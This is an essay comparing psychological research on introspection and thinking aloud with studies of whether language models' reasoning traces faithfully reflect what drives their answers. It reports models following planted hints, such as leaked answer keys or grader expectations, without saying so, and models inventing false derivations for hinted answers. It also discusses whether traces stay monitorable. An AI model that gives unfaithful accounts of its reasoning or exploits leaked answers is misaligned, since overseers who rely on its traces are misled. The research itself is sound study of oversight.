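A related dispute concerns insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way. In one example, a patch of lilies doubles in size every day and covers a whole lake on day 60, and people have to work out when it covered half the lake. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, interrupted people working on such problems and asked some of them to describe their strategies so far. They then solved fewer problems than people who had spent the interruption on an unrelated activity. Again, describing one's strategies after an interruption is different from plain thinking aloud. In some later experiments, people who thought aloud solved as many insight problems in the end as people who worked silently. Byrd and colleagues also cite evidence that thinking aloud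 can help people find a word that goes with three others, such as "tree" with "apple", "family" and "house".

Ericsson's distinction therefore explains many of the apparent failures. It does not explain the results with gambles, and does not easily explain the results with graphs, because those experiments used the kind of instructions he recommends.

### Models with and without a trace

The comparison is in one respect easier to make with language models than with people. A person can't solve the same problem twice as if for the first time, so experimenters have to use different people or different problems. Many language models have a thinking mode that researchers can switch on or off without changing the network, so the same model can answer the same question with and without it.

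Writing a reasoning trace often makes a large difference to a model's accuracy. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. They compared twelve pairs, most of which were the same model with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. In short texts, the typical model without a trace always counted three records correctly, counted ten correctly 30% of the time, and never counted twenty correctly.

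With a trace, the models usually listed the records one at a time, which makes errors less likely. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of counting *N* records correctly is about (1 – γ)ᴺ. An error rate of 2% per record would give the right total about 82% of the time for ten records and 67% for twenty. Shan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the count was high and the text was also long.

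The benefit is smaller and less consistent on other tasks. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tests how well models sort astronomical observations into five classes. Thinking raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model, but made no clear difference for a mid-sized Qwen model and clearly lowered accuracy for a small one. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, thinking raised scores on questions about social intentions by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered scores in several other categories. An overall score for either model would combine these gains and losses, as Russo's four-task average did.

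On other tasks, the trace changes almost nothing. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. Gemma4-31B did four of its tasks nearly perfectly, with essentially the same results whether thinking was on or off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models handled impossible statistics poorly with or without a trace. Sources containing them influenced the models about as much as sources with valid statistics did.

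### Models that reason when told not to

In model comparisons, a model may write out its reasoning even when a researcher has asked for the answer alone. This problem is rare in human studies, where an experimenter can hear whether anyone in the silent group speaks. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports such unrequested reasoning in models with an explicit thinking switch. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing had prevented the model from reasoning in the supposedly direct condition.

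The researchers ran 29 openly available models under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, they asked for only the final answer, without working. In the third, they forced an immediate answer by writing the start of it into the model's reply and allowing at most 16 more tokens. On two mathematics tests, 43% of the answers in the second condition ran past 16 tokens. About two thirds of these longer answers contained at least one real step towards the solution.

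The effect on the measured benefit can be large. The researchers tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on 398 competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode turned off. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the requested answers, 79% of which were long.

The long answers explain most of the gap. Let *C* be accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, *F* accuracy when the answer is forced, and *w* the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short answers as accurate as forced ones, accuracy when the answer is requested is *R* = *wC* + (1 – *w*)*F*. The measured benefit of step-by-step reasoning is then *C* – *R* = (1 – *w*)(*C* – *F*). For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues observed.

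A small measured benefit therefore doesn't show that a model can do without written reasoning. Forcing an answer also has problems, since some models respond oddly when someone else has begun their reply. The comparison is also getting harder to make, because users can no longer turn off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers.

### When writing out steps lowers accuracy

If thinking in words harms people on some tasks, it might harm models on the same ones. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, using six tasks on which psychologists had found that people did worse when they deliberated or explained. They expected models to do worse only where the reason people did worse also applied to models. GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, showed this pattern.

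| Task | Why words or deliberation hurt people | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits an unstated grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Picking out a face seen before | Words are too coarse for faces | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | Explaining favours simple rules | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes |
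| Spotting that two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true makes the contradiction harder to see | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging how much water to put in an empty cup so that it spills at the same tilt as another cup | Imagining the movement works better than words | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments from many facts | People can't hold all the facts in mind | 80% | 87% |

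Liu and colleagues expected step-by-step reasoning to do harm on the first three tasks, and it did in most of the models they tested. They did not expect harm on the others. On the contradictions, GPT-4o's accuracy was already close to chance without the steps, so it could not fall much further. Models have no bodily experience of tilting cups, and they can look back at every fact about the apartments. The apartment figures come from the sets in which the best choice stood out most. On closer choices, reasoning in steps did not improve GPT-4o's results.

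The paper's most quoted figure, a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task, compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasoned, with GPT-4o answering directly. The 23-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence because it doesn't compare different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drop on this task. In the published version, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe the results on the last three tasks as mixed, with some models getting worse.

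The models in that study are old, but later work has found similar effects. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B did better on character tasks with thinking off when it had seen one example. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the length of the traces reduced these failures, which suggests that length causes some of them, though harder questions may also lead to longer traces.

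Writing a trace sometimes changes an answer without making it simply better or worse. People usually take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did, although the sentence is literally true if everyone left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes models favour the literal reading of "some" and "or". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Liu and colleagues, reports that reasoning reduced measured bias by up to 91% in some settings.

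### What a changed answer means

Reasoning traces often fail the standard that psychologists apply to thinking aloud, but the *r* of –.03 in people and the 16 points for Qwen4-Max measure different things. A woman who multiplies 17 by 45 in silence still works out 315 and 450 and can hold them in mind. A model that has to answer at once loses the written steps themselves, and must find the answer within the few passes through its network that the answer allows. A closer human comparison would be to take pencil and paper away from someone doing long division. She might well make more mistakes, but that wouldn't show that her written working had been misleading.

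Psychologists who study thinking aloud mostly want to know how people think when nobody has asked them to speak. If speaking changes the result, a report may accurately describe the thinking that took place and still be a poor guide to silent thinking. This could be true of someone who solves more problems because they must explain each step. A person who reads a model's trace, however, usually wants to know how the model reached that particular answer with the trace, so it doesn't count against the trace if the model answers differently without one.

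The failure does matter when someone uses traces to predict what a model will do without them. A developer who tests a model for bias with thinking on, then releases it with thinking off to save money, may have tested the wrong behaviour, and reading the traces more carefully would not help.

Unchanged accuracy also means something different for a model. In people it is reassuring because, on Ericsson and Simon's account, the words come from information the speaker was already using. A model's accuracy might stay the same because the trace spells out steps the network would otherwise have carried out internally, or because the answer doesn't depend on the trace. *SyntaxBench* favours the second explanation for Gemma4-31B, suggesting that the model's traces added nothing relevant to the decision. Equal scores alone can't establish this, since a model could use its trace on every question and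 still do no better than it would by answering directly.

The more favourable reading is that a trace which changes the answer must be part of how the model reached it. Speaking aloud usually doesn't play this role in human reasoning, although people may sometimes benefit from hearing their own partial results. A rival explanation is that any extra text would help, because it gives the network more computation before it answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tests this by giving models short, correct solutions padded with fluent text that contains no reasoning. The padding added little, while fuller reasoning of similar length raised accuracy by 2 to 25 points over the padded version in every model tested. A different model had written these solutions, so the experiment shows that content can matter, but not how much a model relies on its own text.

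A difference in average accuracy is also weak evidence about any one answer. Qwen4-Max's gain of 16 points means that reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 16% of the questions. The true share could be 30%, if reasoning also turned right answers into wrong ones on 14%. On many of the other questions, the model might have given the same answer without writing anything. The case that a trace played a causal role is much stronger on tasks that a model almost never gets right without one, such as counting twenty records. For the same reason, some researchers use hints that a model can exploit only by writing out steps.

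Even then, the text may help the model without meaning what it appears to mean. A knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner to post a letter, but nobody else could learn about the letter from the knot. Shan and colleagues found a similar but much less extreme case when models listed records without numbering them. The evidence suggested that the network kept a running count internally and updated it with each item. The model needed the list to keep count, and the list was accurate as far as it went, but the count didn't appear in the text.

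The vehicle task gives a more encouraging example. One feature predicted the right label for 80% of the vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique colour. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got every label right by the second or third pass. When it wrote out steps, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the imperfect rule. Liu and colleagues think the written reasoning probably led it to rely on such rules. If so, a reader of those traces could have learned why the model was failing, even though writing them caused the failure. Accuracy scores alone can't confirm that. To find out whether the trace matches the computation, researchers need to edit the trace or change something else that affects the answer.

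## Planting a cause and seeing whether the report mentions it

Experimenters can test whether a report names the real cause of an answer by supplying a cause themselves. They add an influence, such as a hint, show that it changes what people or models answer, and then check whether the reports mention it. This gives them at least one known influence to compare the reports with, which they normally lack because nobody else knows why a person gave an answer.

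To test whether a planted influence mattered, researchers compare answers given with and without it. If a share *p*₁ of people give the target answer with the influence present, and a share *p*₀ give it without, the influence raised that share by *p*₁ − *p*₀. Psychologists usually get the two figures from separate groups of people. With a language model, researchers can put the same question to the same model twice, once with the hint and once without. Comparing the shares shows that the influence changed some answers, but not which ones. Much of the dispute over the human experiments is about this limitation.

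### Maier's two cords

Norman Maier ran the classic experiment in 1931, and Nisbett and Wilson describe it in detail. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most people missed the solution of tying a weight to one cord, swinging it, and catching it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who was wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

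Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. "It just dawned on me" was a typical answer, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted the reports of even the third who had named the right hint, since people who were also shown a useless hint had credited that one instead.

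Ericsson and Simon replied with a detail that accounts of the experiment often leave out. The people who did not report the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did report it. This fits their theory, in which people can report the steps they take towards a solution but have nothing to report when they simply recognise one. It is a good reply to the figure of one third, though people who happened to notice the hint would also have had an extra step to describe. The reply doesn't explain the decoy result, because people who credited the twirling weight gave a false cause as well as leaving out the real one. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, because people may infer what they can't remember, but that is very close to what Nisbett and Wilson were saying.

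### Detergent, stockings and a teacher's accent

Nisbett and Wilson also ran small experiments of their own. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs and later had to name a detergent. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", was meant to bring Tide to mind. All eight pairs they tested made a target answer more common, raising its frequency from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect.

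Many of the students who said nothing about the pairs may have been right. If 10% would have named Tide anyway, and the pair discouraged nobody from naming it, the pair changed the answers of only half of the 20% who named it. A student in the other half who said that his mother used Tide could have been giving the real reason. Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies subjects access to it. Here the cause is a difference between two groups, and a student in one group cannot observe the other. Ericsson and Simon made the same point about the people asked why they had accepted more electric shock than average.

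Nisbett and Wilson had a partial answer. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the word pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0, where no students reported an influence although the pair had apparently affected some, to 244%, where far more reported one than the pair could have affected. These totals would be wrong no matter which students the pairs had influenced, so they are better evidence of inaccurate reporting than one student's failure to mention an influence. But with so few students, the estimate for any single word is rough.

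Nisbett and Wilson originally designed the stockings experiment to test whether the smell of clothes could influence people's choices, and presented it as a consumer survey in shops. The smell had no effect, but the position of the clothes did. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in another, 52 people judged four identical pairs of stockings. In both, people favoured the item on the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected them, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson were unsure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers may hold off choosing until they have seen everything.

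*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about this case, argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper who says that she compared the knits and chose the last pair might be describing her deciding correctly. The pair's position could even have influenced her by making it seem finer. Her introspection may therefore be accurate, but her answer still does not explain her choice well, since the knit was the same in all four pairs. People who read a model's trace usually want to know what caused the answer, so a defence that sets causes aside is of limited help to them.

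In a third study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that these features had made them like him less.

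People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. In one experiment, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said this passage had increased the emotional impact, although students who read the scene without it rated the impact just as high. In another experiment, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a film, and 55% wrongly said the noise had lowered their ratings. But most students in a group that watched the film out of focus correctly said the poor focus had made no difference.

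### Shared theories of what causes what

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using theories they share with others in their culture. That would explain why people name a cause instead of saying they don't know, as they might if they had simply forgotten or overlooked the real one. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one she strongly disliked had come.

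If this explanation is right, someone who knows only the outline of the situation should give much the same reasons as the person who was in it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers made four judgments about her and said how each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what effect such details would have. The table gives the correlations.

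| Judgment | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | –.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows which details ought to matter, but the outsiders were just as accurate (.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. That would be a reasonable standard for reasoning traces too. If a trace gives only the obvious reason for an answer, a reader could have guessed it from the question.

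Smith and Miller reanalysed this experiment and reported clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also criticised the statistical tests in several of the related studies. The correlations in the table compare group averages for only five details, so they can't show whether readers who were especially put off by the spilled coffee also reported that it had affected them. Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson's position couldn't be falsified, which seems less fair. Evidence that people regularly explain their own choices better than outsiders do would count against that position, and more recent experiments have found people's reports of their own choices to be much more accurate.

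Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose their situations "in large part because we felt that subjects would be wrong". They added that the attempt mostly failed, because most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and they predicted the effects no better than their subjects reported them. But studies chosen this way can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, just as a collection of optical illusions can't show how often people misjudge lengths.

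They also conceded that shoppers might have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies did not show that people could never be accurate. People might be accurate, for example, if an experimenter told them to pay close attention to a process and then interrupted them in the middle of it. Reports given during a task could therefore still be accurate, which gives some support to Ericsson and Simon's complaint about late questions, although the students who named Tide had to explain themselves right after the task.

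### Hints in models' questions

Turpin and colleagues applied the design to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options. This resembles the stockings result, but these were early models, which wrote out their reasoning without the reinforcement learning that later reasoning models receive.

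Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

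Newer results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with similar hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer for a given question. The hint counted as influential if the model switched from another answer to the hinted one, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace relied on the hint, and found that 69.7% did. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size poorly predicted how often it acknowledged hints.

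| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's formatting gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic marking system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got the answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

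Nisbett and Wilson's theory doesn't explain this pattern very well. An expert's opinion is a plausible and respectable reason for choosing an answer, yet the models mentioned it much less often than a stolen answer key. Perhaps models comment on a hint mainly when something about it seems wrong. Consistent with this, Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

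Models differ enough in how often they credit influential hints to change what a reader can infer from a trace that doesn't mention one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer, and suppose the model never credits a hint that had no influence. A trace that doesn't credit the hint lowers that probability only to 43% if the model credits influential hints 25% of the time, but to 9% if it credits them 90% of the time.

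These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and the judge was more lenient. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study by Young, compares three ways of judging the same 10,276 traces. A search for key phrases gave 74.4%, the same search with a panel of three models for unclear cases gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the search with the panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. The phrase search counted a mention of the professor's belief as acknowledgement, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Someone in Maier's laboratory could likewise have noticed the moving cord without thinking it had helped.

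Young also searched for key words in both the traces and the answers that users see. About 87.5% of the traces contained them, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young thinks models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers, but the models were asked only to select an option, and a short answer leaves out most of the other reasoning too.

### Hints that arrive through tools

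Models that work as agents often get information from emails, documents and search results, so a hint in the user's message may be an unusually easy case. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 openly available models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model received evidence of the user's preferences, such as being liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

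The researchers required the trace to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also all met it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between user messages and tools by at most 7 points.

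This experiment establishes the cause less firmly than Young's does, because each preference had only two sides and an answer could match the user's side by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the evidence, but answers still matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time. If the models used evidence from tools less, a larger share of those matches would be due to chance, which could explain part of the gap.

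### Hints that need written working

A model can follow most of these hints without writing out any reasoning, because the hint gives the answer directly. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested hints that a model could exploit only through complex reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether traces contain enough information to monitor models in practice, even if they leave things out. With these hints, the models were almost always faithful, according to PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, a news summary of the work. METR also built a detector that usually identified when a model had used a hint, even if its trace was unfaithful.

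Emmons and colleagues tested the same idea on Google's Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gave a rule for working out the answer, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is then 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. The researchers gave each model only questions it could usually answer correctly, so that it wouldn't take the hint because it didn't know the answer.

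All eleven models followed simple hints more often than they would have chosen the same option by chance. The researchers took the rate at which each model followed a hint without acknowledging it and subtracted the rate at which it picked the same option without a hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the openly available models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, though it received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

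*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which found that the model used clues "substantially less frequently" than its predecessors and that tests using planted clues had become less informative. But the results for GPT-5.5 show that a simple hint can still influence a recent model without appearing in its trace.

The finding about complex hints resembles Ericsson and Simon's observation about Maier's subjects, since in both cases the hint appears in the report when using it took several steps. But the finding is limited as evidence. When a model ignored a complex hint, Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether it had failed to work the hint out or whether having to spell out the calculation had made it less likely to use the hint. They also counted a complex hint as disclosed if the trace contained the calculation, whether or not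 the trace mentioned that the answer came from a hint.

Models differ in which hints they can work out without writing. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately each model worked out hints with and without a trace. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, the trace raised accuracy by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Future models may be able to do more without writing. For now, models usually write out the calculation even when they don't need to. Across all the types of complex hint, they used the hint without showing the working at most 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from training and that other training could remove it.

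### Leaving out a hint and giving a false reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness. A trace compresses a lot of computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and a hint may be one of them. On three small models, the usual test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful, and they then examined the same models in other ways.

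Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer every question 128 times. If *n* of the answers followed the hint, and *c* of those had traces that mentioned it, the chance that at least one of *k* traces drawn from those *n* mentions it is 1 – C(*n* – *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* items from *a*. For Gemma 3 4B, with a professor's opinion as the hint, this chance was close to 90% for 16 traces. It stayed below 50% for the two Llama models, and extra traces made little difference with less conspicuous hints. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise with more traces as a sign that the traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach about 89% with 16 traces (1 – 0.87¹⁶), and someone checking a particular answer usually has just one trace to read.

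Their other argument is stronger. They took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint, chose those that did not mention the hint, and gave them to the same model with the hint removed from the question. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer, given the original question *x* and its original trace *c*, and let *c*ₕ be the trace written under the hint. The effect that passes through the text is then *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) – *p*(*x*, *c*). With the professor hint, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on every set of questions. The traces had therefore helped change the answer and were not just justifications for a choice the model had already made.

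A trace can pass on an influence without mentioning it, though, and that omission may matter most to someone trying to find out what influenced a model. The study also had a weak judge. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning a hint actually mentioned one, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests using only traces without any of the hint's words, their conclusions held. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

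The human experiments do not settle this dispute, because their task was different. Nisbett and Wilson asked people for the causes of a choice they had already made, and in the stockings study they asked specifically about position. A model writes its trace before answering, and in the usual hint test nobody asks it to list its influences. METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad rather than "a purported narrative" of the model's reasoning. A pupil who copies one figure of a sum from a neighbour is unlikely to write "copied" beside it. Her working is then incomplete, but she hasn't given a false account of where the figure came from.

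A trace that doesn't mention a hint may therefore just be leaving it out, whereas confabulation requires a false account. By Duncker's rule, an omission is weak evidence of what someone was thinking, even in people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares models' traces to the reports of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects because both can be coherent and convincing without representing the process behind the answer. That is true, but the comparison fits better when someone asks a model afterwards why it gave its answer.

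A closer human counterpart to the hint test would be to plant a cause while people think aloud. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1937 study by Durkin in which people thought aloud while solving block puzzles, though Durkin planted no hints. Some solutions seemed to come to them suddenly, but their earlier remarks always revealed the steps that had led there. This suggests that Maier's subjects might have revealed more if they had been thinking aloud throughout.

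Some traces omit the hint and substitute another argument for the answer. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to versions of the model OLMo-3 from successive stages of its training. After the model had learned to imitate worked examples, it often described the conflict openly in its traces, with statements such as "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". After the next stage, in which it learned from preferences between pairs of responses, it followed fewer hints. But when it did follow one, it tended to find a new argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. The share of hint-following traces that did not acknowledge relying on the hint rose from 43% to 57%. Researchers have also seen a network work backwards from a hinted answer and invent arithmetic to support it. Such a trace gives a false derivation, which is much closer than omitting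 the hint to what people did when they credited Maier's decoy.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes an intermediate case, in which a hint can nudge a model's choices as it reasons. The resulting trace sounds plausible, and a reader checking the logic may find no errors. The article argues that a model could do some harm in this way but could not carry out a complex scheme. That would fit the results with complex hints, but a bias can affect a decision about a loan or a job without being written down.

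Hint tests can detect only the influence that the researcher thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) discusses traces that are unfaithful without any planted hint. In one example, the trace gives a television show's being a big hit as the reason for choosing it, much like the students who said that Tide was the best-known detergent. The paper also cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each trace can look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when a researcher compares the two answers.

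## Checking reports against the choices people and models make

A hint test checks a report against one influence that the researcher planted. Researchers can also check reports without planting anything, by using a long series of ordinary choices. They estimate from the choices how heavily a person weighed each feature of the options, then compare the estimates with the weights the person reports. The method covers only the features that the researchers recorded.

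Suppose a woman is choosing between two homes to rent. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. If she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, A is worth 0.695 to her and B is worth 0.48. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.755 to 0.255. Many sets of weights would fit a single choice of A, but far fewer would fit 100 choices between different pairs of homes. Researchers often estimate the weights by logistic regression, which assumes that she chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(–Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ – *b*ᵢ))), where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two homes' scores on feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The regression finds the weights that make her choices most probable.

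### Card sorters and their rules

The experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed in 1980 used simpler choices. In one, Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48% of trials. When the experimenters rewarded correct rules instead, people stated a correct rule on 93% of trials but placed only 77% of the cards correctly. Verplanck and Oskamp concluded that the rules people stated no longer matched how they sorted the cards.

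Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963 and found mundane explanations for both gaps. With two piles, a person who guesses is right half the time. If people know the answer on a share *k* of trials and guess on the rest, they place *k* + (1 – *k*)/2 of the cards correctly. A score of 71.8% then means that they knew the answer on 43.6% of trials, which is close to the share on which they stated a correct rule. The other gap arose because the rules were ambiguous for the pictures on the cards. When the experimenters told people the rules, those people misplaced just as many cards. Dulany and O'Connell also compared each stated rule with the placement that went with it, and found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

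Behaviour could hardly be more consistent than that, but the test was easy. Stating a rule just before placing a card nearly announces where the card will go, and people may then feel bound to put it there. Frankel and colleagues ran a harder test in 1970. After runs of 30 trials without feedback, they asked people what they had based their responses on, and the answers accounted for more than 90% of the responses.

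Wilson tested in the 1970s whether such rules are complete. People learning a concept wrote down their current rule, in about eight words on average, and sorted a set of examples. A week later they sorted the set again using only what they had written, and so did strangers. People's second sorts were closer to the strangers' sorts than to their own first ones, so they must have known something at the time that they did not write down. Still, all the sorts agreed closely.

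### Homes, films and nine features

Everyday choices usually depend on several features at once, and earlier attempts to compare the weights people say they give those features with their actual choices had mixed results. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, partly attribute this to studies from the 1970s and 1980s assuming that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Many people take shortcuts, and in the new data only 40% of people weighed and added up all the features.

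Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine features. Two used imaginary rental homes, and the other used real films and had people watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single feature, treating all the features that mattered as equally important, or noting which option was better on a feature but not by how much.

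| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| The same, for each person's three weightiest features only | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| People who reported their method fully correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

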